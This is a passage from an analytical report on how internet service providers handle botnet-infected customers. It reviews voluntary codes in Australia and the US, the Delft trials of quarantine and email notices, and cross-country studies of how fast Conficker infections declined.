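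Telstra, one of the large ISPs, followed the icode but disagreed with the IIA's voluntary approach, complaining that it gave smaller ISPs no incentive to comply, as iTnews reported in *IIA softens approach on botnets* (2012). Telstra had a commercial reason to want its competitors to bear the same costs, but it was right that companies could stay out, and TPG, the fourth-largest ISP, had done so. John Lindsay, an IIA director who also worked for the ISP Internode, ruled out registration because, he said, compliance was already in ISPs' interests. In the same interview he called ISPs that did not adopt the code "reckless", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-interest would lead them to adopt it.

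Internode escalated about 800 threats a month and had its support staff talk customers through the repair. Lindsay did not know of Internode or any other ISP blocking anyone's access. But other ISPs had told ACMA in 2009 that they used temporary suspensions and walled gardens. It is unclear how often they did so.

Customers were less hostile to intervention than ISPs feared, at least in principle. In a 2008 survey of 1,000 home users by AusCERT, an Australian security response organisation, 92% wanted their ISP to tell them about an infection, and 61% thought it preferable for the ISP to limit them to a few websites while they fixed it. Only 29% were prepared to be cut off completely, so customers might have resisted the committee's proposal for disconnection.

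### The 2013 review

By April 2013 the icode had 34 signatories, which served about 90% of Australian home internet users. Thirty of them received ACMA's reports, as did 102 organisations that had not signed. The department concluded that the icode was "operating largely as intended".

It had little evidence for this. Signatories were supposed to tell the IIA periodically what they had done to comply, or publish it on their websites. ISPs told the reviewers that this was not happening, and the department inferred that the IIA was not enforcing the rule. Even complete reports would have been of limited use, because signatories were not asked for the number of infections found, the number of customers contacted, how many responded or how long repairs took. The only clear figure the reviewers had was the number of signatories.

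The department tried to fill the gap with surveys. It approached all 34 signatories and ten other ISPs, and received replies from ten signatories and two of the others. Many of those that did not reply felt they had already given their views at meetings. All 12 respondents took ACMA's reports, and all but one said they contacted customers about infections. These answers are encouraging, but they are self-reported and cover fewer than a third of the signatories.

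The customer surveys provide more evidence on whether notices were worth sending. Of the customers whose ISP told them about an infection, 61% had not already known about it. Around 94% of those who received help from their ISP found it useful. But ISPs followed up in only about one case in five, so they often did not learn whether the help had worked. Only 10% of internet users said their ISP had ever contacted them about a specific security problem. The department called this "very few", but it could not tell whether 10% was too low because it did not know how many customers had been infected.

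"Operating largely as intended" can therefore mean only that ISPs seemed to be doing the kinds of things the icode listed. The department did not show that infections had fallen, and its nine recommendations seem to cover things a working scheme would already have had. It asked for clear triggers for contacting a customer, a reasonable time limit for acting, a system for helping customers who were repeatedly infected, compliance reports with fixed dates, and figures on infections and responses.

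Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, had already judged the Australian code much more harshly in a 2011 submission to US officials, who were considering a similar one. He wrote that SANS had analysed the Australian experience and found "insignificant" reductions in bots at participating ISPs. He wanted any American version to aim for a 50% cut, with weekly or monthly counts of the bots in each ISP's address space.

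Paller gave no data or method, and the icode had been running for less than a year, so his finding is weak evidence that the icode failed. It also does not quite contradict the department's finding, since he was talking about infections and the department was talking mostly about activity. His proposal for regular counts is sounder. Outsiders can count the bad addresses in an ISP's network using sinkholes and spam traps, so the counts would not have depended on ISPs filing reports.

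The department also lacked the data to settle the dispute over whether the code should be compulsory. It considered it premature to recommend anything stricter until it knew more, so it proposed keeping the icode voluntary "for now". The weakness in this reasoning is that the data was missing because the code was voluntary. ISPs that reported nothing ran less risk of regulation than ISPs that reported bad results.

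### What became of the icode

The IIA later dissolved, and Communications Alliance, the telecommunications industry's association, took over the code and published a revised edition, *iCode*, in August 2014. The revision adopted the department's advice on scope and wording but left out most of the advice that would have let anyone check compliance.

| Recommended in 2013 | In the 2014 edition |
|---|---|
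| State an objective under each heading | Added |
| Cover phones, tablets and mobile providers | Added |
| Set a clear trigger for contacting customers | ISPs should have procedures that aim to contact a customer once they learn of a likely infection |
| Set a reasonable time limit for acting | None |
| Require figures on infections and responses | None |
| Require compliance reports by fixed dates | None; ISPs are "encouraged" to track their own activities |
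| Review the code about every 18 months | Every five years, or earlier if required |

An ISP could still comply by doing one item under each heading. The first five-yearly review would have been due by August 2019. It is unclear whether that review took place, or how many ISPs still follow the code.

### The American code

In the United States, a working group of the Communications Security, Reliability and Interoperability Council (CSRIC), which advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote a code. The group included ISPs, software companies, universities and government departments, and it studied the Australian and Japanese schemes. Its report, *U.S. Anti-Bot Code of Conduct (ABCs) for Internet Service Providers (ISPs)* (2012), covers home broadband and stresses that the code "does not require any particular activity".

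A participating ISP had to take meaningful action in each of five areas: education, detection, notification, remediation and collaboration with other ISPs. According to the summary in *The Anti-Bot Code of Conduct for Internet Service Providers* by M3AAWG, an industry association that fights online abuse, an ISP could meet both the detection and notification requirements by helping customers find infections for themselves. It could therefore join without looking for bots or warning any customers. M3AAWG's descriptions of the five areas do not mention slowing or quarantining an infected connection, which the icode at least listed as options.

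M3AAWG lists five participants: AT&T, CenturyLink, Comcast, Cox and Time Warner Cable. An iTnews article, *US Govt 'iCode' code of conduct approved*, named these five as committed, along with Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon, all of which had staff in the working group. At the launch, the Online Trust Alliance, an industry group, expected the code to cover 51% of American households with broadband. The Australian reviewers cited this figure to show that their own code's 90% coverage compared well. Both percentages count the customers of companies that joined, and neither measures how many infected customers received a warning.

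### Why ISPs hesitated, and why nobody could count the bots

The working group was due to report in September 2012 on barriers to joining. Its chairman, Michael O'Reirdan, also chaired M3AAWG, then called MAAWG. The year before, MAAWG had set out the industry's main worries in comments to the Department of Commerce. MAAWG (2011) feared that customers would sue, either because they thought the ISP had spied on them or because their computer went wrong after the ISP tried to help. It wanted ISPs to have limited immunity from such suits, but opposed giving them the complete immunity of a common carrier, a company that carries whatever its customers send, because they would then have less reason to fight bots.

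Immunity would not stop annoyed customers from changing provider, so MAAWG expected many ISPs to prefer a "light touch" unless all their competitors had strong incentives to meet the same standard. This reasoning is close to the Australian committee's argument for a compulsory code, though MAAWG did not draw that conclusion.

The other worry was support costs. MAAWG calculated that if 100,000 people a week contacted a national help centre and each took an hour of a technician's time, the centre would need 2,500 technicians working 40 hours a week. At $60,000 each, they would cost $150 million a year. The estimate depends heavily on how many people ask for help. A year later O'Reirdan told Dark Reading, an online security magazine, that the number of customers who called back after a notice was "trivial" at the ISPs that had joined. The low number of calls would keep support costs down, but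 it may also be a sign of poor remediation. Some customers who did not call presumably fixed their machines alone, and others must have ignored the notice, as most participants did in NICT's mock living room.

Seven months after the launch, Dark Reading found no measurable results. It cited figures from the security company Kindsight, which found malware in 6% of North American households in the first quarter of 2012 and 6.5% in the third. The working group discussed these figures in a draft of its report on measurement, *Botnet Metrics*, from December 2012, and gave several reasons why they could not show whether the code was working:

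- They covered all malware, much of which does not turn a computer into a bot.
- They mixed customers of participating ISPs with everyone else's, and Americans with other North Americans.
- They counted a household with one infected device out of six as infected.

The draft's own figures also illustrate the problem. One blocklist of spam-sending addresses implied that about 0.07% of American users had a bot, while Kindsight's rate for households was roughly 90 times as high. The two sources measured different things, but a policymaker trying to learn how common bots were could have used either.

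Better data would have been expensive. At the 0.07% infection rate, researchers would have to check about 492,000 computers to find 350 infected users at one ISP. If each scan took an hour, the technicians' pay alone would come to $12.3 million for a single snapshot of that ISP. Asking ISPs for their own counts would be cheaper, but the working group doubted that ISPs would share them, because the public might take a high count as a sign of badly infected customers rather than good detection. Comparing infections before and after the code was also difficult, because many of the important ISPs had already been doing much of what it recommended. Quarantine complicated measurement too, because outsiders cannot see a bot in a walled garden and may take it for a clean machine.

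The working group acknowledged that it had no summary measure of whether the code worked, and recommended pilot programmes and case studies to develop one. It also suggested that the FCC might judge ISPs on public data from third parties, which could push ISPs that disagreed with the results to release their own. Paller had proposed much the same kind of pressure. M3AAWG (2014) published figures supplied by ISPs for 2012 and 2013, in what it called the first report of its kind. The figures covered the number of infected subscribers and the percentage notified, but not whether anyone removed the infection.

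### Aisuru and Kimwolf

More than a decade after the code, American home connections were supplying traffic for some of the largest denial-of-service attacks on record. Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's leaked source code, controlled an estimated 300,000 routers, cameras and similar devices in 2025. One of its attacks, on 6 October, briefly reached 29.6 terabits per second, nearly fifty times the size of the Mirai attack that took the Krebs on Security website offline in 2016.

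Most of the evidence on where the traffic came from was provided by Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the Australian ISP Global Secure Layer, who gave Krebs on Security his logs of an attack of over 15 terabits per second on 8 October. Eleven of the twenty networks that sent the most traffic were American ISPs. Among these, AT&T's customers sent the most, followed by those of Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon. Four of these five were on iTnews's list of ISPs committed to the 2012 code, so signing it did not keep an ISP's network from becoming a major source of attacks. This does not prove that the code was useless, because the logs rank ISPs by total traffic and the biggest companies have the most customers to infect.

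Krebs on Security asked the companies for comment. Charter said it monitored attacks in both directions, acted where it could, offered customers security software and encouraged them to buy trusted devices. Comcast said its network was "not experiencing impacts" and could handle the traffic. Neither quoted reply mentions warning or quarantining infected customers, and Comcast's covers only the effect on its own network, not on the victims of the attacks.

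Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, said that many ISPs were well defended against incoming attacks but much less prepared for outgoing ones, which now routinely exceeded a terabit per second. He also said that Aisuru had grown after US authorities dismantled a rival, Rapper Bot, in August 2025 and the remaining botnets divided up Rapper Bot's devices. Even after someone restarts and cleans a device, he said, it is generally infected again within minutes of going back online. A remediation rate therefore means little for such devices unless their owners also fix the security weakness or throw the devices away.

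Later that October, Aisuru's controllers began to focus on renting out infected devices as residential proxies. Kimwolf, the botnet of Android TV boxes, had more than two million devices by January 2026. In March 2026, the authorities seized the infrastructure of four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf.

### Whose problem is an infected customer?

In January 2026 Corey Smith (2026), who worked for a small ISP, started a thread called *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet* on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, asking larger ISPs for help in stopping the traffic from infected customers. Benjamin Hatton (2026), also from a small ISP, explained why talking to customers did not work. When his company told them that their streaming box was using up the whole connection, they objected that they had bought it from Walmart or Amazon, or suspected the ISP of trying to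 sell them cable television. Another participant had seen owners of these boxes advise one another on social media to switch off their ISP's security features.

Mel Beckman (2026) told Hatton that an ISP must monitor and suppress malicious traffic leaving its network, and pay for a filtering service if necessary, as a cost of doing business. But he thought the infected devices were the customers' problem. He compared the ISP to a taxi driver, who is not responsible for the food poisoning a passenger got at a restaurant. Mike Simpson called this victim-blaming. He argued that customers hardly notice the attacks and cannot be expected to know that a device from a shop is dangerous. In his view, the ISP should solve the problem because the combined traffic hurts it, particularly if it handed out cheap routers that could not be updated.

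The taxi comparison leaves out the attack's victims, because a passenger with food poisoning mainly harms himself. Beckman's own position on outgoing traffic takes those victims into account. It also separates two duties that the codes had treated as one, since an ISP can be responsible for stopping the attack without being responsible for repairing the device.

Jon Lewis (2026), an engineer at Blue Stream Fiber, gave a practical reason to keep them apart. He had logged in to one infected customer's router and found the internal address of the infected device. He could trace the address only to an unfamiliar Chinese manufacturer, so he still did not know what the device was. Even if the customer found it, there might be no way to clean it or prevent reinfection. Lewis concluded that getting customers' equipment cleaned up was a "non-starter".

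Stopping the traffic is also difficult because an ISP has to find it first. Beckman argued that the traffic from each infected home looks like ordinary web traffic, and that only someone who can compare many networks can see the attack. William Herrin replied that an ISP needed to recognise only one of the things a bot did. Lewis's experience partly supports Herrin. His company was testing a list of known command servers, and he had identified some of its infected customers by diverting traffic bound for those servers, though the list was incomplete.

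Suresh Ramasubramanian wanted ISPs to go further and cut off infected customers. He asked in Smith's thread what had happened to the walled gardens that Comcast and others had once been working on, but nobody answered him directly. Beckman agreed that ISPs could disconnect customers they had identified and leave them to clean up their own home networks. Barry Greene (2026) recommended identifying them with Shadowserver's daily reports, which include addresses that attack victims have submitted. ACMA had been sending Australian ISPs similar lists, based partly on Shadowserver's data, since the 2000s. In 2026, American ISPs still had to decide for themselves whether to request such a list and how to act on it.

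## How quarantine works and what trials of it found

Quarantine is the strongest step an ISP can take short of closing a customer's account, but until 2018 nobody had published a study of whether it worked. Researchers at Delft University of Technology then studied walled gardens in three papers. Their results help separate the effect of cutting off a customer from the effect of sending a warning or waiting.

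### Strict and leaky walled gardens

Livingood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of walled garden. A strict one blocks almost everything except a list of permitted sites. A leaky one allows access to everything except destinations the ISP considers malicious, but interrupts the customer's browsing with a notice, perhaps every ten minutes or in response to one web request in five.

With either design, the ISP can tell the customer about the infection while cutting the bot off from its controller. The strict design also interrupts unrelated activity, such as an internet phone call or a game on a console that has no browser to display the notice. The ISP may then have to maintain a long list of exceptions.

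A leaky garden avoids most of this disruption, so Livingood and colleagues think it makes more sense. But a customer who does not open a browser can stay in it without knowing, and meanwhile the bot can do any damage that the ISP has not thought to block.

M3AAWG's *Best Common Practices for the Use of a Walled Garden* (2007, revised 2015) requires ISPs to keep internet telephone service working during quarantine so customers can make emergency calls. It also recommends letting customers out of quarantine immediately, on trust, even if they only ask to use the connection as it is for a while.

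Deciding when to let a customer out of quarantine is difficult. An ISP can let the customer decide, which suits a walled garden meant mainly to deliver a notice. It can instead require a clean machine, but it often cannot check for one, especially when several devices share one address. It may also need to confirm that the customer, not the bot, sent the request to leave. If a customer keeps refusing to fix the problem, Livingood and colleagues suggest a series of steps that can end with closing the account. They make no technical recommendation on refusal because they regard it as a business issue.

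Customers can find it just as hard to tell whether they have succeeded. In *The Worst User Experience In Computer Security?*, Shostack describes cleaning a relative's computer on Comcast's Xfinity service and still seeing Comcast's warnings in the browser. The warnings did not include the malware's name or the time Comcast had last detected it, and he could not ask for a new scan. He had studied at length how malware spreads, but he could not tell whether the computer was clean.

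### One customer's route through quarantine

The ISP that worked with the Delft researchers used a strict walled garden. The three papers do not name the ISP, but it was probably KPN, a Dutch provider. Altena (2018), a co-author of all three papers, wrote her thesis on infection notices for KPN's abuse department.

Suppose a home customer's security camera is infected with Mirai. The camera probes a honeypot, and the customer's IP address appears in the daily abuse feed that Shadowserver sends to the ISP. The ISP then moves the customer's whole connection into the walled garden. When the customer next tries to open a web page, they see a notice about the infection and advice on removing it. The ISP also emails them the same text. They can still reach 41 permitted sites, including antivirus companies, Microsoft's updates, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people.

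The customer can get out in three ways:

1. **Self-release.** The connection returns as soon as the customer submits a form about their clean-up, even an empty one, according to Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*. This option disappears after two quarantines within 30 days.
2. **Release by staff.** The customer contacts the abuse desk, which may ask for evidence such as the log of an antivirus scan.
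3. **Expiry.** The ISP restores the connection automatically after 30 days.

The abuse desk cannot see whether the infection is gone, so it learns that a clean-up failed only if the customer appears in the abuse feed again.

Many infected customers were never quarantined. The ISP exempted business and mobile customers, quarantined no one at weekends, and could quarantine only 100 customers at a time. It could also exempt victims of ransomware (malware that locks the owner's files and demands payment), since they already knew about the infection and might need the internet to recover their files. The ISP quarantined 59% of the customers in Shadowserver's main report on infected machines and 22% of those in a separate sinkhole report.

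### What happened to 1,208 quarantined customers

*Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), the first of the three papers, covers 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers between April and October 2017. The researchers counted a customer as clean if Shadowserver did not report the same infection again within 30 days of release. By this measure, 73% were clean after their first quarantine. Most quarantines lasted less than a day, but a quarter lasted more than three days.

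Two-thirds of customers released themselves the first time they were quarantined, and 71% of them were clean afterwards, compared with 75% of those whom staff released. Asking for evidence therefore seems to have made little difference at this stage, even though customers could release themselves without doing anything. However, customers who turned to staff may have had harder infections, so the small gap does not prove that the checks were useless.

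Clean-up was less successful in the second quarantine. Only 48% of the customers who released themselves were clean afterwards, compared with 63% of those who went through staff. Among customers who released themselves, those who stayed infected spent a median of under four hours in their second quarantine, while those who got clean spent about eight. The two groups had hardly differed in the first quarantine, so some people had probably learned to click through the form. Three customers were quarantined seven times in six months. The ISP therefore has good reason to withdraw self-release from repeat cases.

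The 42 customers who waited out their first 30 days did best, with about 86% clean. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that automatic updates might have removed the malware. If so, some infections disappear without the owner doing anything, and quarantine does not account for the whole 73%. The study had no control group, so it could not show how many customers would have recovered anyway.

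### The Mirai trial

Çetin and colleagues addressed this problem in their study of Mirai. Of the 220 customers in the study, 97 were quarantined between June and October 2017, and the researchers only observed them. From November, they randomly assigned another 123 to quarantine, an email, or no notice for 14 days. They also followed infected customers on the ISP's business network and its cheaper brand, neither of which sent notices about Mirai.

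| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Randomised: quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Randomised: email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Randomised: no notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Observed: quarantine, older notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Observed: cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Observed: business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

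The researchers tracked infections with Shadowserver's reports, honeypots and their darknet. These sources can miss an infected device for days, so the researchers kept watching for another 21 days and counted any customer who reappeared in the data as never having been clean.

Quarantine raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points compared with sending no notice, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036 for the difference in how long infections lasted). The gap was 34 points when compared with the business network. But businesses had different devices, such as video-conferencing equipment, and probably switched them off less often, so some of the larger gap is due to differences between the customers.

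The 18-point figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is imprecise because each group had only about 40 people. A standard calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 33 points.

Most of the 92% would thus have been clean within two weeks anyway, probably mainly because Mirai is usually stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. In the group without notices, about 37% of infections appeared only once or twice in the darknet data and disappeared from it within an hour.

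The percentages also leave out the protection that quarantine gives other people. A strict walled garden protects them as soon as the ISP imposes it, whether or not the customer ever finds the infected device. Even if every customer would eventually have recovered without help, quarantine would have prevented the attacks their devices made in the meantime.

The reason the devices stayed clean is less clear, since a restart does not change a weak password. The researchers infected seven devices with Mirai in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online. Six were reinfected, after 48 minutes on average, which fits Dobbins's warning that cleaned devices generally do not stay clean for long. Yet only five of the 97 observed customers reappeared in the data during the following five months.

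Some customers had solved the problem by unplugging the device. About 40% of those in quarantine told the ISP that they had disconnected something, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. But most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least 21 days, so unplugging cannot be the whole explanation, and the researchers had no good one.

The results may not apply to malware that survives a restart. In *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (2022), Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues studied QSnatch, which infects network storage devices and survives restarts. They estimated that 30% of infections lasted more than 180 days.

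### Did emails really do nothing?

The Mirai trial found no observable effect from emails, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. By the same kind of calculation, the effect of an email could be anywhere from about 15 points worse than no notice to 21 points better.

A later trial found a large benefit from notifying customers, whether by quarantine or email. In 2019, Rodríguez and colleagues randomly assigned 177 customers with Mirai or related malware to quarantine, an email or no immediate notice, and interviewed 95 of them by telephone. Of the 50 interviewed customers who had received a notice, 43 (86%) got rid of the infection, compared with 23 of the 45 (51%) who had not. However, a mail-server fault left only 16 people in the email group, 11 of whom gave interviews, so the trial provides little evidence on how quarantine compares with email.

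In the interviews, 92% of the notified customers said they had taken at least one of the five steps listed in the notice, but only 24% had taken all five.

The best evidence on emails comes from the third Delft paper, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019). It studied 1,688 home customers whose devices ran services that attackers could abuse, though the devices were not necessarily infected. An attacker sends such a device a small request that appears to come from the victim, and the device sends the victim a much larger reply. With enough of these devices, the attacker can overwhelm the victim's connection.

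The researchers did not assign these customers to groups, but the ISP's routine did so almost at random. The ISP dealt with these problems only on Thursdays, using Wednesday's reports, which listed addresses in random order. It put customers in the walled garden until it was full, emailed others until it reached a quota, and left the rest alone. The researchers counted a problem as fixed if the device did not appear in Shadowserver's reports throughout January 2018.

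| Treatment | Customers | Fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quarantine only | 247 | 87% |
| Email only | 169 | 75% |
| Both, on different days | 80 | 81% |
| No notice of any kind | 1,000 | 53% |

The remaining 192 customers received no notice about these services, but the ISP quarantined them for another problem, usually one with a similar remedy. Of these customers, 96% fixed the services too.

In this study, the share of customers who fixed the problem was 22 points higher with an email than with no notice, and quarantine added another 12 points. The benefit of a notice is probably larger than these figures suggest. Nearly 30% of the customers without a notice appeared in the reports only once, perhaps because someone had briefly connected a device at a friend's house. Almost none of the notified customers appeared only once. Excluding these one-time appearances would lower the share that fixed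 the problem without a notice to roughly a third, but would hardly change the gap between email and quarantine.

The two studies are compatible. Mirai often disappears when someone restarts a device, so an email can add little, while an exposed service usually stays exposed until someone changes a setting. The Mirai trial could also have missed an effect of this size. Çetin and colleagues leave open whether quarantine's extra 12 points justify its higher cost and the complaints it causes. For problems like these, an ISP could reasonably start with an email and quarantine only the customers who do not respond. This approach does not suit an ongoing attack, because the victims cannot wait for the customer to read an email.

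### Customers who did not want to fix the problem

In the same study, 18% of the notified customers were unwilling to act or denied that they had a problem. Most understood what the ISP wanted, but doing it would have meant losing something they used. Some needed the exposed settings to play online games or reach their files. One customer used them to watch his security camera when he was away, and argued that changing them would make his house less safe. Another had paid a technician to set up his modem that way.

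These customers resemble the operator of an AI agent more closely than the owner of an infected TV box does, because they had chosen the arrangement that put others at risk and wanted to keep it. Repeated quarantine did not work well on them, and some complained that the ISP had quarantined them several times over settings they needed to keep. Çetin and colleagues suggest that the ISP might hold off on quarantine and ask these customers to find another way to prevent abuse.

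### Help-desk calls, complaints and lost work

Quarantine got customers' attention but disrupted their lives. In the Mirai study, Çetin and colleagues counted customers' reactions by reading the messages and help-desk records of those who had received a notice.

| Reaction | Email only (40 customers) | Quarantine, older notice (97) | Quarantine, clearer notice (40) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contacted the help desk | 7.5% | 45.4% | 52.5% |
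| Asked for additional help | 5.0% | 42.3% | 20.0% |
| Said they could not work | 0% | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Complained about the disruption | 0% | 13.4% | 2.5% |
| Threatened to cancel | 0% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

The older notice used terms such as Telnet and SSH and buried the instructions in the text. The clearer one gave numbered steps and explained that the infected device was probably a video recorder, camera or printer, not a computer. Even so, 30% of the customers who received the clearer notice said they had run a virus scanner, which does not clean an infected camera. These customers took longer to remove the infection, but about 90% of them did so within two weeks.

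Complaints fell from 13.4% to 2.5% with the clearer notice, but the 2.5% was a single customer. The ISP also introduced the new notice months after the old one, when more people may have heard about infected household devices. The share of customers who contacted the help desk did not fall. Clean-up improved from 88% to 92%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The other two studies had larger samples, and their figures are closer to those for the older notice. About 10% of the 1,208 customers in Çetin and colleagues' 2018 study complained, and 3% threatened to cancel. Among the customers whom the ISP notified about abusable services, 11% complained and 2% threatened to cancel. An ISP can probably expect about one customer in ten to complain. None of the studies reported how many customers cancelled.

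Even customers' empty threats to leave could deter ISPs from quarantining them, because winning new customers is expensive. The 2018 paper warns that ISPs without a walled garden might have a competitive advantage over those with one. MAAWG had a similar fear when it predicted that ISPs would prefer a "light touch".

Of the 76 customers interviewed in the Mirai study, 22% said they were satisfied with how the ISP had handled the problem, and 12% were unhappy or angry. Some asked for a warning before the ISP cut them off. Others wanted to reach the abuse staff in the evening or at weekends, since customers who could no longer release themselves from quarantine had to wait until staff were available.

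Mistaken quarantines were harder to resolve. In a few cases in the 2018 study, a customer paid a technician who found no infection and sent them back to the abuse desk to report a false positive, which prolonged their quarantine. It is unclear how many of these machines were clean, since a technician can miss an infection.

### Notices that looked like fraud

Customers sometimes took the notices for scams. In interviews for the Mirai study, two of the 16 people in the email group said they had distrusted the message, as did six of the 42 who received the older quarantine notice. None of the 18 who received the clearer notice said so. Distrust was far more common in NICT's mock living room, where 83% of those who read the email found it suspicious.

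The other two studies give lower figures, about 2% and 1%, but these count only customers who contacted the ISP with their doubts, so they would exclude people who distrusted a notice and ignored it. Two customers checked whether an email was genuine by replying to it, which would not have protected them if a criminal had sent it.

A walled garden is harder to fake than an email because an ordinary scammer cannot easily cut off someone's connection. M3AAWG still requires the notice to contain something that identifies it as genuine, such as the customer's account number.

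Only eight of the 16 interviewed customers in the email group remembered receiving an email, which was a more basic problem than distrust. The ISP had the right address for everyone who said they had not received one. By contrast, 58 of the 60 interviewed customers who had been quarantined remembered the notice.

### Business customers were exempt

This ISP never quarantined business customers, presumably because an interruption would cost them more. Their Mirai infections lasted the longest, with a median of 198 hours, or just over eight days.

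The exemption also makes the trials less useful to compute providers, many of whose customers are businesses. The closest evidence comes from people who ran small businesses on home connections, who were the angriest customers in both the 2018 study and the Mirai study. Their businesses included shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic. Some owners' card terminals stopped working, and two shop owners said they had to close until they had fixed the problem. Several calculated their losses and demanded the money from the ISP.

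Çetin and colleagues suggest offering such customers an affordable business subscription, which would take them out of the walled garden. This would reduce complaints, but their infected devices could keep attacking other people unless the ISP found another way to deal with infected businesses.

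## Whether the national schemes reduced infections

The Delft trials tested quarantine and emails on the customers of one ISP. Researchers have studied whether national schemes lowered infections by comparing countries that had schemes with those that did not. Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology co-wrote all the main comparisons, so they are not fully independent of one another.

### Why bots are hard to count

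Sinkholes and spam traps record IP addresses, and one machine can appear under many of them. German ISPs typically gave each customer a new address every 24 hours, so an infected computer might appear seven times in a week's log. A Dutch customer could keep the same address for months, and an infected computer there might appear only once. The count can also be too low, because several devices in a home usually share an address and some ISPs put many customers behind a single one. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, left India out of their comparison for this reason. Their 2013 sinkhole data contained 120 million addresses from Conficker, a botnet they later estimated at nearly a million machines.

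The totals also change for reasons other than clean-up. A spam trap detects a bot only while someone is using it to send spam, and spammers now need far fewer bots than they once did. Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*, cite an estimate that spam fell from a peak of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion by 2012.

ISPs can also distort the count. Some block port 25, which computers use to send email directly to other networks, and this hides infected customers from spam traps. In their spam study for the OECD, van Eeten and colleagues found several cases where such a block reduced spam only briefly. Within about a month, the bots were sending as much spam as before through the ISP's own mail servers.

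### Six years of Conficker

Conficker avoids many of these problems. This worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself, appeared in November 2008. It exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched, and later versions also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. Every day, infected machines tried to contact a new list of 250 domains for instructions. Security companies, domain registries and researchers worked out the lists in advance, took control of the domains and directed the traffic to sinkholes.

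The attackers eventually abandoned the botnet, so later changes in its size mostly reflect people cleaning or replacing their computers. False positives were rare, as in other sinkhole data.

Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. They counted the different addresses seen each hour, because few machines change address within an hour. This count misses computers that are switched off but still allows a fair comparison of how fast infections fell. They removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures and divided the counts by each country's number of broadband subscribers.

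The curves had a similar shape everywhere. Infections grew, levelled off and then shrank by a roughly constant percentage. The researchers described the decline with this equation:

bots(t) = H·exp(−γ(t − tP)), for t ≥ tP

- bots(t) is the number of bots at time t, measured here in weeks and relative to the number of subscribers.
- tP is the time of the peak.
- H is the number of bots at the peak.
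- γ (gamma) is the decay rate, so a larger γ means faster clean-up.
- exp is the exponential function.

The median decay rate, γ, was 0.009 a week. At that rate, infections fall by about 37% a year (1 − exp(−0.009 × 52)) and halve in about 77 weeks (ln 2 ÷ 0.009). The annual fall ranged from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

The study lists Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands as having national schemes. Their decay rates were scattered among those of the other countries. A test comparing the two groups gave p = 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

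Peak Conficker infections varied far more between countries, from 0.01% of broadband subscribers to over 1%. After adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, the researchers found that technical development and software piracy together explained 78% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Other things equal, countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times those of countries with low piracy, probably because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, fearing that an update will disable their copy.

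The 78% applies to the peak, not to how quickly people removed the infection. The peak is also a poor test of the newer schemes because it typically came in the last weeks of 2010, when the German centre had been open for about three months and Australia's icode was just taking effect.

In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. Owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other users to replace or upgrade their computers. Such owners may also be the least likely to respond to a notice.

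### Could the Conficker study have missed an effect?

Participants in the German and Dutch schemes told Asghari and colleagues that they had sent ISPs the Conficker data. The ISPs may not have acted on it because defenders had already disarmed the botnet and other infections were more urgent. Asghari and colleagues argue that, if so, the schemes failed to get ISPs to act.

They also argue that machines infected with Conficker were still worth cleaning because other malware could get in. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15% of the addresses in a sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, also appeared in the Conficker data. Comparing the lists day by day lowers the overlap to 6%, which is still high for two botnets that each infected a small share of users. The overlap is a good reason to clean up Conficker, but it is not evidence of whether the schemes worked better against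 botnets that ISPs took seriously.

Staff at eco, which ran the German centre, said that much of Germany's response to Conficker took place before the centre opened. If that response dealt with the easiest cases, the remaining ones would have disappeared more slowly. Germany's decay rate would then understate the country's overall effort, but the earlier work would not be an effect of the centre.

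The study also counts Japan and the Netherlands as having a scheme during periods when little or nothing was running. Japan's Cyber Clean Center closed in March 2011 and ACTIVE began reporting only in November 2013, so Japan seems to have had no comparable government scheme for much of the decline. The Dutch scheme, AbuseHUB, was not fully operational in the early years.

Six countries are also too few to detect a modest effect. By a standard calculation for this kind of test, the result would have been statistically significant only if scheme countries had done better than non-scheme countries in about 75% of all possible pairings. The study is good evidence that the schemes did not greatly speed up the clean-up of Conficker, but the test could have missed a modest improvement.

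### Other botnets and the European support centres

The spam study is slightly more favourable to government efforts. A summary by one of its authors for the Internet Governance Project reports that these efforts "seem to help reduce infection rates at ISPs", though the conference version calls the evidence "limited". The OECD published the study in 2010, too early for it to cover the later results of the German centre or the icode.

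The tenfold differences the study found between similar ISPs were quite stable over time, even though attacks changed rapidly. They are therefore more likely to reflect the ISPs' practices or types of customer than the luck of which botnet was active. Yet even the good ISPs were probably dealing with only a fraction of the bots on their networks.

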